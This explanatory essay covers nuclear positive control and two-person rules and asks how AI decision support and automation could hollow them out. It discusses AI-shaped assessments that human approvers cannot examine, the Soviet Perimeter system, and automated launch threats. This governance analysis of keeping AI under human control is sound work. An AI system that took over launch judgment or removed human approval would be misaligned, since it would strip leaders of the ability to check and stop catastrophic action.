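# Positive control and two-person rules as safeguards for AI-run militaries

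## How nuclear orders are given, and where AI now enters military command

Positive control is the rule that a military force acts only on an affirmative, authenticated order. The two-person rule requires two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present or agree at a critical step. Both are best known from nuclear forces, where they work alongside coded locks on the weapons (permissive action links). Both rules are meant to ensure that the weapons work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never otherwise.

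Armed forces increasingly use software for the work that precedes an order to use force, from sorting intelligence to drafting strike options. Nuclear safeguards may no longer preserve human authority over nuclear weapons if the people who authenticate and approve orders depend on information that AI produced. Commanders of conventional forces may also want to adopt these safeguards, and would then have to decide who gives the second approval. To make both problems easier to understand, this section explains how a nuclear order is given, using the American procedure because so much of it is public.

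### From warning to launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The other steps in the process inform the president's decision, prove that the order came from the president, or carry it out.

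The system for giving nuclear orders was shaped by the threat of a surprise missile attack, and in that case the sequence begins with a warning. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report that draws on interviews with former officials, describes the process in detail. Satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the aerospace warning command in Colorado (NORAD), to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way.

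Ground-based radars provide a second look. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear communications describes the principle of "dual phenomenology," in which the assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. But the radars do not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its flight, so a president acting quickly could decide before radar data is available.

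Advisers and officers then join an emergency conference call, usually starting with lower-ranking people and adding more senior ones until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the command center would probably bring the president in immediately. The participants describe the threat and the possible responses. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a case, the "football", with a book of preplanned strike options that lawyers have reviewed. The president may choose one, ask STRATCOM to build another if time allows, or wait. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, so analysts cited by the Congressional Research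 Service put the time for the decision itself at under ten minutes.

To order a strike, the president proves his identity to the command center with a code on a personal card. Staff there turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encoded text of reportedly about 150 characters, which could take a minute to send. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads.

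The launch crews act last, checking the message against codes from a locked safe. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews jointly control each squadron of 50. Each crew enters the plan number, unlocks the missiles with the codes in the message and, at the set time, turns its keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles. As Knight-Boyle points out, six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead. On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles could launch after about fifteen. Nobody can recall either type after launch.

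A missile crew can establish that an order is authentic, but according to Knight-Boyle it has "effectively no context" about why the order came or whether an attack is under way, and so cannot judge whether the order is lawful. Only the senior officers at the command center and the STRATCOM commander have enough information to question the order, because they can see the warning data. They advise and verify, but their consent is not required. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. His job in a decision conference would be to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

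What those officers can do with their information depends on how much time they have. If a president raised the subject unprompted, with no missiles in the air, they could stop and ask what was going on. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have done so. In the ten-minute case, there might be no one with both the knowledge and the time to catch a mistaken warning.

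### The authority and the systems that carry it

Specialists separate two things that outsiders tend to run together. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the exercise of authority: the president directing nuclear forces through established lines of command. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, procedures and systems through which nuclear forces are warned, ordered and directed. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts it as a difference between ways and means. Shanahan, a lieutenant general, lists five functions on the NC2 side:

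- managing the forces,
- planning,
- monitoring the situation,
- deciding,
- directing the forces once someone has decided.

NC3 consists of the satellites, radars, radio links, command posts and airborne backups that make those functions possible, together with their operators and procedures. By one estimate, it has about 250 separate systems.

A government can therefore leave the authority where it was and still greatly change how it works. Suppose an intelligence agency uses an image-recognition model to count missile launchers, and the president hears the count in a briefing. The president is still the sole authority, and the model may be outside NC3, but it has affected what the president believes. Shanahan considers this indirect influence a serious danger in its own right, since leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events.

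### What the surety standards cover

Nuclear surety is the combined set of safety, security and control measures that keep nuclear weapons from accidental, unauthorized or inadvertent use. The US military works to four surety standards. For years they stood in a directive numbered DoDD 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). An instruction with the same number replaced it in December 2024: the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). In plain words, the current standards aim to prevent the following:

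1. A nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned.
2. Deliberate arming, launch or release of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. Inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions or in any credible abnormal ones.
4. Unauthorized access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release.

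The last of these changed most. The older directive called only for "adequate security". *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a Department of Defense press release, quotes an official as saying that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960, and attributes the revision to the growing use of digital technology in nuclear systems. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department and the services publish their own implementing rules. The instruction also defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

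Now take a president who orders a launch because of a false warning. The order comes from competent authority, the crews authenticate it, no one has tampered with a weapon and nothing has gone off by accident. All four standards hold. They concern what happens to the weapon, and they leave open whether the person who gives the order has been told the truth. (The department covers command and control itself in a separate, classified directive, so the public standards are not the whole rulebook.)

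### In, on and out of the loop

People discussing AI and weapons rely heavily on three phrases about a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, selects and acts. With a human *in* the loop, the system stops at a set point and waits for a person to approve. With a human *on* the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts and no person can intervene.

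An air-defense gun could be set up in either arrangement. In the first, it tracks an incoming object and holds fire until the operator presses a button. In the second, it fires unless the operator presses a button in time. If the operator has fainted, only the second gun fires. Positive control treats the absence of an order as an order to hold, so at the point of release it is compatible only with the first arrangement. The US government has also promised the first arrangement for nuclear weapons, in a pledge that covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as those that execute it.

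The loop vocabulary fits autonomous weapons well. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a human who formally decides, and it need not be connected to a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* observes that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers both kinds of weapon but not decision-support systems.

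Their memo includes an invented but realistic case. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, then returns a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the analyst learns that the target is about to move, they ask for new options that use only what is already overhead. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast and revises its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

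Several humans, including a lawyer, are in the loop here by any definition. But the software selected and ranked the places on the list, and it produced the harm estimate that the lawyer is weighing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. The case is an illustration and cannot show how often that leads to a wrong strike. It does show why phrases such as "human in the loop" are a poor guide to decision support, since they describe who acts last but not how much of the choice was still open by then.

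### How things stand in 2026

Military use of AI in this supporting role is well past the experimental stage. Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI in recent operations, most notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They described the department as focused on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe decision-support systems in operational use, including in Iran. They add that Anthropic's model Claude is "reportedly" part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform.

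GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to generative AI tools, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to trade press coverage cited in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). That figure includes everyone who has used the portal, whether a clerk summarizing a travel regulation or a planner comparing strike options. It is therefore good evidence of how familiar the tools have become, but very weak evidence about their part in the use of force.

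AI's use in nuclear operations is less well documented. Scharre and Depp said that integrating AI there is "clearly taking a back seat" for the time being but has not stopped, and they gave AI in NC3 cybersecurity as their example. That goes slightly beyond what Shanahan had found in September 2025, when he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He did consider it all but certain that AI would enter neighboring systems.

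The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI is already entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The organization campaigns for safety reviews of nuclear systems, so it has a reason to stress the urgency. Still, the two assessments conflict less than they seem to. There are few AI projects inside NC3, but many more AI systems that might influence a nuclear decision, because the intelligence services and conventional forces that inform such decisions have adopted AI quickly. The broader count is the relevant one for judging how much protection human approval provides.

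None of this amounts to an AI-run military, which is best understood as the far end of a scale. Between the top authority and the weapon are several posts: the analyst who reads the sensors, the officer who judges the warning, the planner who drafts options, the adviser who presents them, the staff who encode and send the order, and the crew that carries it out. Software can assist the person in a post or fill the post itself. The more posts it fills, the further along the scale a force is, until people remain only at the top and perhaps at a few points of approval. The uses reported from Iran are near the start of the scale, since they help analysts and planners. Nichols wants the department to go much further and organize AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own, as subordinates of human commanders who are responsible for the risk. This is only a proposal, and it draws on his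 experience with a set of computers he runs in his basement as a hobby.

Movement along the scale affects the nuclear safeguards in two ways. A two-person rule cannot apply where software has replaced both officers. Where the officers remain, they may turn their keys because of an assessment that no person made. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can yet define meaningful human control when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. Missile crews have always acted on grounds they could not examine, which was acceptable because someone higher up could examine them. If the officers at the command center and the president they advise come to depend on machine assessments that they cannot examine either, it is unclear what their approval would safeguard.

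## Positive control and the always/never dilemma

### Two meanings of the phrase

In 1958 the chief of staff of the US Air Force feared that his nuclear bombers were too vulnerable to a surprise attack. Early warning was poor, the government had no quick way to reach a decision, and the air force lacked authority to launch the bombers while it waited for one. His top-secret *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, later published by the State Department, proposed that the bombers could take off before any decision to attack. Crews would fly to a set point on their route, then turn for home unless they had received a "go" word. In recent tests, 95% of the aircraft had received it.

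Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, called this system "Positive Control". Burr's (2010) introduction to a set of Air Force films describes an early trial in which B-52s from a base in Maine stayed in the air around the clock. Their crews heard frequent radio messages that needed no reply, and only a differently labeled message would have committed them to combat. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews who got an order to proceed still had to check it with their base.

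The rule let the Air Force send its bombers toward their targets on a doubtful warning because they could turn back. The chief of staff wrote that he would not want to launch missiles, which cannot turn back, on a warning that might be false. The rule also relied on crews to obey it. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

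Analysts often use "positive control" in a different sense. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, uses it for the assurance that nuclear weapons "always can be used". Its counterpart, "negative control", covers whatever prevents their use in all other cases. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, cites Jerome Conley, who treats the design of a command system as a balance between positive and negative controls.

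The same event can count as a success under one meaning and a failure under the other. Suppose the president orders an attack, but one bomber's radio is dead, so its crew hears nothing and flies home. Positive control has worked in SAC's sense, since the crew received no order and did not attack, but it has failed in the analysts' sense, since a valid order had no effect. From here on, "positive control" has SAC's meaning, and "assured use" refers to the analysts' version.

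### The dilemma and its third demand

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver discussed the always/never dilemma, the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Scott Sagan took up the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage that the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that American leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge range of Soviet targets at any hour, even after a devastating attack on the United States. They also wanted there never to be a serious accident or unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that they had asked the military "to do the impossible", and that it had done less well than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

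The demands conflict because many measures that serve one harm the other. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives two examples. Letting commanders use nuclear weapons on their own judgment speeds up the response but leaves fewer people to stop a mistaken launch. Many layers of approval make a mistaken launch less likely, but they slow the response, and an enemy may destroy the weapons or kill the leader before the approvals are complete. SAC's rule could also prevent a response, because if the 1958 test had been a war, the 5% of aircraft that missed the "go" word would have returned to base without attacking.

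Feaver distinguished two ways for a government to settle the conflict. Under *assertive* command, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves, while under *delegative* command, lower-ranking officers have it. Arceneaux objects that this is too static, because every state must eventually hand its weapons to the people who will fire them. He therefore sorts states by when they do so, and adds a *conditional* type. Delegative states hand over their weapons in peacetime, conditional states early in a crisis, and assertive states late in a crisis. He classifies China as assertive, and Russia and North Korea as conditional. Russia requires the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, and in peacetime it stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles. In a crisis it would probably move warheads to the bases and remove the coded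 locks, so a safeguard that looks strong in peacetime may be gone when the danger is greatest.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) turns the dilemma into a trilemma by adding civilian control. Political leaders wanted much tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. Civilian control is a separate demand because generals could run a force that always worked and never had an accident, and still decide for themselves when to fight. General Curtis LeMay, who then led SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Even if he had read the situation correctly, a general rather than a civilian leader would have decided to start a nuclear war.

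### What an extra key costs and gains

Simple probability shows how much assured use a government gives up when it adds a key-holder, a person whose consent counts toward release. Suppose each key-holder is available to carry out a proper order with probability 0.95 and wrongly consents to an improper one with probability 0.01. Suppose also that key-holders are independent, so one's absence or mistake makes another's no more likely. The 0.95 is close to SAC's test result, though that test concerned aircraft receiving a message. The 0.01 is only a convenient round number.

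| Consent required | Chance of acting when it should | Chance of acting when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Two of two | 0.9025 | 0.0001 |
| One of two | 0.9975 | 0.0199 |
| Two of three | about 0.993 | about 0.0003 |

If each key-holder has a 95% chance of being available and a 1% chance of wrongly approving a release, independently of the other, requiring both to act makes wrongful release a hundred times rarer than with one key-holder (0.01 × 0.01). But it almost doubles the chance that a proper order fails, from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If either person can act alone, proper orders fail only once in 400 cases, but wrongful releases are nearly twice as common as with a single key-holder.

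Two of three is a quorum rule, under which any *k* of *n* key-holders are enough for release. The chance of release is the chance that exactly two people consent plus the chance that all three do. That is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.99275 for a proper order and 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298 for an improper one. In general, if each person consents with probability *p*, the chance of release is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *i* people consent, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

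A two-of-three quorum is better than a single key-holder at both carrying out proper orders and preventing wrongful release, as long as each person is available more than half the time and errs less than half the time. Compared with requiring two of two, it cuts the failure rate for proper orders from 9.75% to about 0.7%, while wrongful release becomes three times as likely but remains rare. It also requires a third person who is entitled and competent to judge, and whom an enemy might bribe, deceive or kill.

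Small differences in the last column matter because a safeguard has to work every time. Over 100 occasions on which release would be wrong, a single key-holder has a 63% chance of consenting at least once. The chance of at least one wrongful release is 1% if both of two key-holders must consent, and about 3% if two of three must.

The American missile squadron combines both kinds of rule, since a launch requires both officers in a crew to turn their keys and two of the five crews to do so. If each officer had the rates assumed above, the squadron would carry out a proper order with probability 0.9996 and an improper one about once in ten million times. The second figure assumes that officers err independently, which is not a safe assumption for a real squadron. All ten officers receive the same message, so a convincing forgery may lead all of them to turn their keys.

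If the key-holders always failed together, every rule in the table would perform the same as a single key-holder, at 0.95 and 0.01. The gains come entirely from key-holders failing independently. Some of that independence is lost whenever one report persuades several of them or one attack cuts several of them off.

Militaries try to measure the chance that a proper order works. Hayes obtained a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command that defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. The command also grades the radio links between its launch-control aircraft and the missile fields, rating 99% connectivity as satisfactory and less than 96% as unacceptable. But it leaves the reliability of command procedures out of its estimates of whether a warhead will arrive. In an example Hayes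 invented, a weapon works 90% of the time and its crew receives and acts on the order 85% of the time. The combined figure is 76.5%, well below the 90% that a planner might assume.

Drawing on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, Hayes also doubts that peacetime tests can predict wartime performance. During a nuclear attack, explosions would disrupt radio signals, aircraft would move out of range and generators would run out of fuel. The chance of getting a message through would change from minute to minute, and many links could fail at once.

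### Predelegation

A government can give permission in advance in case the leader is dead or out of contact when the order is needed, a practice called predelegation. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time to get a decision from him or his successor. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority from his administration to Gerald Ford's. One plan provided for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a strike on only one of the two countries and keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these permissions in 1976. The public does not know whether any remain.

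Feaver and Geers argue that predelegation has a sound legal basis. The advance instructions replace the orders the leader presumably would have given, and the leader can make them as narrow as he likes and resume control when communications return. Predelegation is also cheap compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

Predelegation is dangerous because the commander must be able to release weapons without a code from above, since the people who would send it may be dead. As Feaver and Geers put it, he must be able to make an unauthorized use "look authorized" to everyone below him. He can therefore release weapons even when the conditions for his permission have not been met. At the assumed error rate, if the president and seven commanders could each release weapons alone, the chance of a wrongful release on a given occasion would be nearly 8%. Davis would ban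 predelegation except under high or extreme alert. He thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack, which removes much of the need for predelegation.

Predelegation removes positive control over the commander but keeps it over the missile crew. The crew still waits for an authenticated order, while the commander already has permission to use the weapons and needs only to decide that the conditions for using them have arrived. Eisenhower's instructions authorized commanders to use the weapons but did not order them to, so a commander who doubted the evidence could wait.

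### Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to transfer launch authority automatically. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

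A SAC bomber crew that heard nothing had to go home, whereas in Perimeter silence helped to transfer the power to launch. Perimeter also required evidence of an explosion, which guarded against a simple radio failure. But the two conditions were not fully independent, because a single explosion near the leadership, whatever its cause, could have both set off the sensors and cut the link. The official in the bunker was the last safeguard, and he might have had only information from the system to judge what was happening outside.

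Perimeter was designed for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could use automation for aggression instead. They start from the economist Thomas Schelling's comparison of nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch automatically would do so anyway, which may make the threat easier to believe.

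To test this, they asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague warning. In two surveys of the public, each person then read one of two explicit nuclear threats. In one, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In a third survey, 117 members of Parliament read both threats.

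In the first survey, of 800 people, those who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled version. They were also more worried about an accidental launch, and about 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group. But their text had stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. When the researchers removed that line for a second survey of about 1,060 people, respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

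The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the human-controlled one, a difference that was not significant. They were still about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

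The 2026 article reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but it does not give separate results for politicians and the public. Its finding on credibility is stronger than the earlier paper's results for politicians. Respondents were also told that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that, and the enemy would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what leaders would do in a war. The results make it plausible that a reckless government would see an advantage in automation, but they do not show that the threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose building such systems.

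The scenario does show a motive for abandoning positive control other than surviving an attack. An automated threat is stronger when its owner cannot easily call it off, so the ability to hold back weakens the owner's bargaining position. A false detection would then lead straight to a launch, because the automated system in the experiment has no person to judge whether a warning is real. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, made that judgment in 1983 when a warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. He decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain.

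### When orders stop arriving

A defender of such machines could reply that they only carry out an earlier order. The leader chose the conditions and switched the system on, much as governments once gave naval captains instructions for when nobody could reach them at sea. Feaver and Geers's legal case for predelegation rests on similar reasoning. Delay alone cannot be the objection either, because a missile in flight also carries out an earlier order that nobody can withdraw.

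When a crew launches a missile on an ordinary order, someone has already judged that the time to attack has come. A leader who activates an automatic system has judged only that an attack would be right if certain things happened. Someone or something must later establish that they have happened and that the leader would still want the attack. The captain can judge both, and can notice circumstances that the instructions don't cover. The machine can check only the conditions its designers gave it. If it acts because communications have failed, a leader who has changed his mind cannot reach it to call off the attack.

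So an automatic system can carry out an earlier order and still break positive control. A state's own law might well accept the earlier order as authorization for the launch, but positive control also requires an affirmative order to act now, and without one, forces must hold. A machine that launches when orders stop arriving reverses this rule. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, reversed it only in part, because a person still had to order the launch after the system had given him the authority.

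Two defense writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States may need an automated nuclear response system based on AI. According to the online article *Nuclear command and control*, a defense law for fiscal year 2025 bars AI efforts from compromising the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human action". A fully automatic launcher would violate that principle, but a system like Perimeter, in which an officer in a bunker acts on whatever the machine reports, might not.

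## The two-person rule and what it certifies

A second key-holder makes a force safer only by catching what the first one gets wrong. The general American rule, set out in a Department of Defense (2014) safety manual, is that at least two authorized people must be present for any operation with a nuclear weapon or certain designated parts. Both must also be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it.

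The Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a commander authorizes the members of a team, and a supervisor verifies that each of them:

- holds a personnel reliability certification,
- knows the surety requirements of the task,
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure,
- has completed surety training,
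- has orders to perform the task.

The two-person rule requires team members to be able to detect a wrong act, not just to be present. A guard who watches a technician connect a cable can confirm that the technician was not alone, but if the guard doesn't know which cable belongs where, the two are not a valid team. Team members must also stop a wrong act at once and report it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the instruction in force before 2020, failing to do so was an offense under military law.

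The Air Force claimed less for the rule in 2020 than it had in 2013. In 2013, it said the purpose was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act on a weapon. In the 2020 text, the aim is to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer wording fits better with the Department of Defense manual, in which every safeguard is one layer among several.

### No-lone zones and reliable people

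A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances and forbids signs outside that would reveal them. Someone who is alone within reach of a weapon for long enough to tamper with it has caused a violation, even without touching anything. But in a team of three, one member may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of sight of the others, if nobody can reach the weapon from there.

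The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. People who are not qualified to serve on a two-person team may enter only for a specific task, and a full team must escort them. A visiting electrician, for example, needs two escorts who know enough about the electrician's work to recognize a wrong act.

The rule also depends on the character and health of the people on the team. The military screens them through the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Department of Defense (2016) brought under the broader name of personnel reliability assurance. The program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, command-and-control systems, weapons-grade material, or the codes and devices used to authenticate orders. The military assesses them before they start and throughout their time in the job. Two people whose certification is still provisional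 may not form a team.

The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from two-person teams. This information covers how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and set off an unauthorized nuclear explosion. The ideal team member knows the task well enough to recognize a wrong act, but does not know how to bypass those protections.

The two-person rule does not protect against two people who agree to break it. To guard against that, the Air Force adds split knowledge and split handling, which divide the information or components needed for a launch so that no two-person team ever has them all. In the missile force, no individual, courier team or installation team may hold a combination of codes that would reveal everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

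### Inside a Minuteman launch control center

Two officers staff each underground center that controls Minuteman III missiles. For much of the shift, only one of them has to be awake. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act when the danger is greater, such as when the container of sealed authenticators is unlocked, someone has inserted code values, the seals on a launch panel are in doubt, or the blast door is not secured. Both must also be awake when a visitor is in the room, unless the visitor is one of a few senior commanders who meet conditions such as not knowing the current unlock codes.

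Each step in carrying out an order requires both officers. The safe that holds the authenticators has two locks, and each officer can open only one. Both then compare the message with the authenticators, and both must be satisfied before either sends a command to enable or launch a missile. They turn their keys at separate controls. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes the principle as placing the controls too far apart for one person to reach both in a short time. Its example is the Titan II, an older missile whose two launch switches had to be turned simultaneously.

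A launch normally requires votes from two of the squadron's five centers. The missile rules also provide for a launch command from a single center, which starts a timer of at least 30 minutes so that the other centers can notice the command and inhibit it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin to inhibit it immediately.

The timer makes sense only if a lone vote takes effect when time runs out. That would allow the last surviving center to carry out an order after an attack had destroyed the other four. It also means that half an hour of silence from the other centers counts as consent, whereas positive control treats silence as an order to hold. The exception is narrow, since two officers must still authenticate an order and turn their keys. But it shows that even this system gives up some protection against wrongful launch to make sure that a proper order works.

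The power to inhibit protects the squadron against one rogue or mistaken crew, but it doesn't let one crew veto a valid order, because two other crews who agree can still launch. It works only while a second center can monitor the first, so the Air Force requires at least two centers to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. If one center can launch a missile that no other center can monitor and inhibit, someone must lock that missile's safety switch or fit safing pins until normal conditions return.

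A squadron with only one working center normally cannot launch from it. The installed control panel carries only the code to inhibit a launch, and the launch panels stay at the main base under two-person control. At higher states of readiness, the Air Force may take the launch panels to the center. Two full crews must then be on duty there, with at least two officers awake, and both crews must authenticate an order. This restores the number of officers to four, but they are no longer separated. They share a room and its radios, so a forged message or a damaged receiver would affect all four.

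### What two turned keys establish

When the procedure works, two turned keys establish that two qualified people found the order valid and together performed the act it called for, but not that the order was wise or lawful, or that the warning behind it was true.

The Air Force makes a similar distinction for the engineers who design weapon systems. For safety purposes, targeting data that arrives through national command channels is "considered valid upon receipt", and the weapon system must then protect it as critical. This division of labor is sensible, because a missile's guidance computer shouldn't evaluate its target. But the crew receives almost no context for an order, so it can do little more than the computer to evaluate one.

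Commanders may depart from most safety rules in an emergency, and an immediate threat to people or to a weapon can justify breaking even the two-person rule. But no emergency justifies using a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The two-person rule also cannot cover a pilot alone in a single-seat aircraft. The Air Force forbids provisionally certified pilots to fly such aircraft when they are loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may. Nobody else is in the cockpit to notice or stop a wrong act, so control has to come from the pilot's reliability and from devices on the weapon.

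### Minot in 2007, Malmstrom in 2014

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared a B-52 to carry twelve cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all of them should have carried dummy payloads, but six carried nuclear warheads. Each missile had a small window that showed what was inside, yet none of the crews who took the missiles out of storage, towed them and loaded them checked. A navigator inspected only the missiles on one wing, which did carry dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized that the warheads were missing from storage.

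More than two people were present at every stage, and any of them could have checked for warheads, but none did because they believed someone had already removed them. That belief also meant that nobody applied the two-person rule, since it applies to nuclear weapons and nobody thought they were handling any. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. A third airman on each crew would have made little difference if he had believed the same thing.

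The Department of Defense has a different safeguard against a related danger, firing a real warhead in a flight test. Before the test, crews must use three methods together to verify that the test unit is not a weapon. They inspect seals and serial numbers, look for physical or electrical features that distinguish a test unit, and measure its radiation as close to the test as practical. The rule covers test units and would not have applied at Minot, but it is a useful contrast because a radiation reading does not depend on what the crew expects to find.

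In the second case, which the Air Force disclosed in January 2014, missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. The Air Force took more than 90 officers, roughly half of the base's missile crews, off duty during the investigation. Others had known about the cheating and had not reported it. The passing score was 90%, but officers felt pressure to score 100% because commanders used the results in deciding promotions.

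The cheating at Malmstrom is weaker evidence about the two-person rule than the Minot incident. No launch check failed, and an officer who cheats to turn 95% into 100% may still know the job. The cheating matters because the rule depends on each officer reporting the other's deviations, and many officers at Malmstrom had learned not to report. Reliability screening could easily miss this because it assesses people one at a time, and two crew members who share a bad habit might each pass.

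### Four conditions

The rules and the two cases suggest that a second person adds protection only under certain conditions, one of which is competence in the particular task. The Air Force tests surety knowledge with a closed-book exam of at least 20 randomly drawn questions and repeats the training every 15 months. The passing score is 80%, so a person can qualify while getting one question in five wrong. That might be adequate for general knowledge of the rules, but passing is weak evidence that someone would notice a particular wrong act at the end of a long shift.

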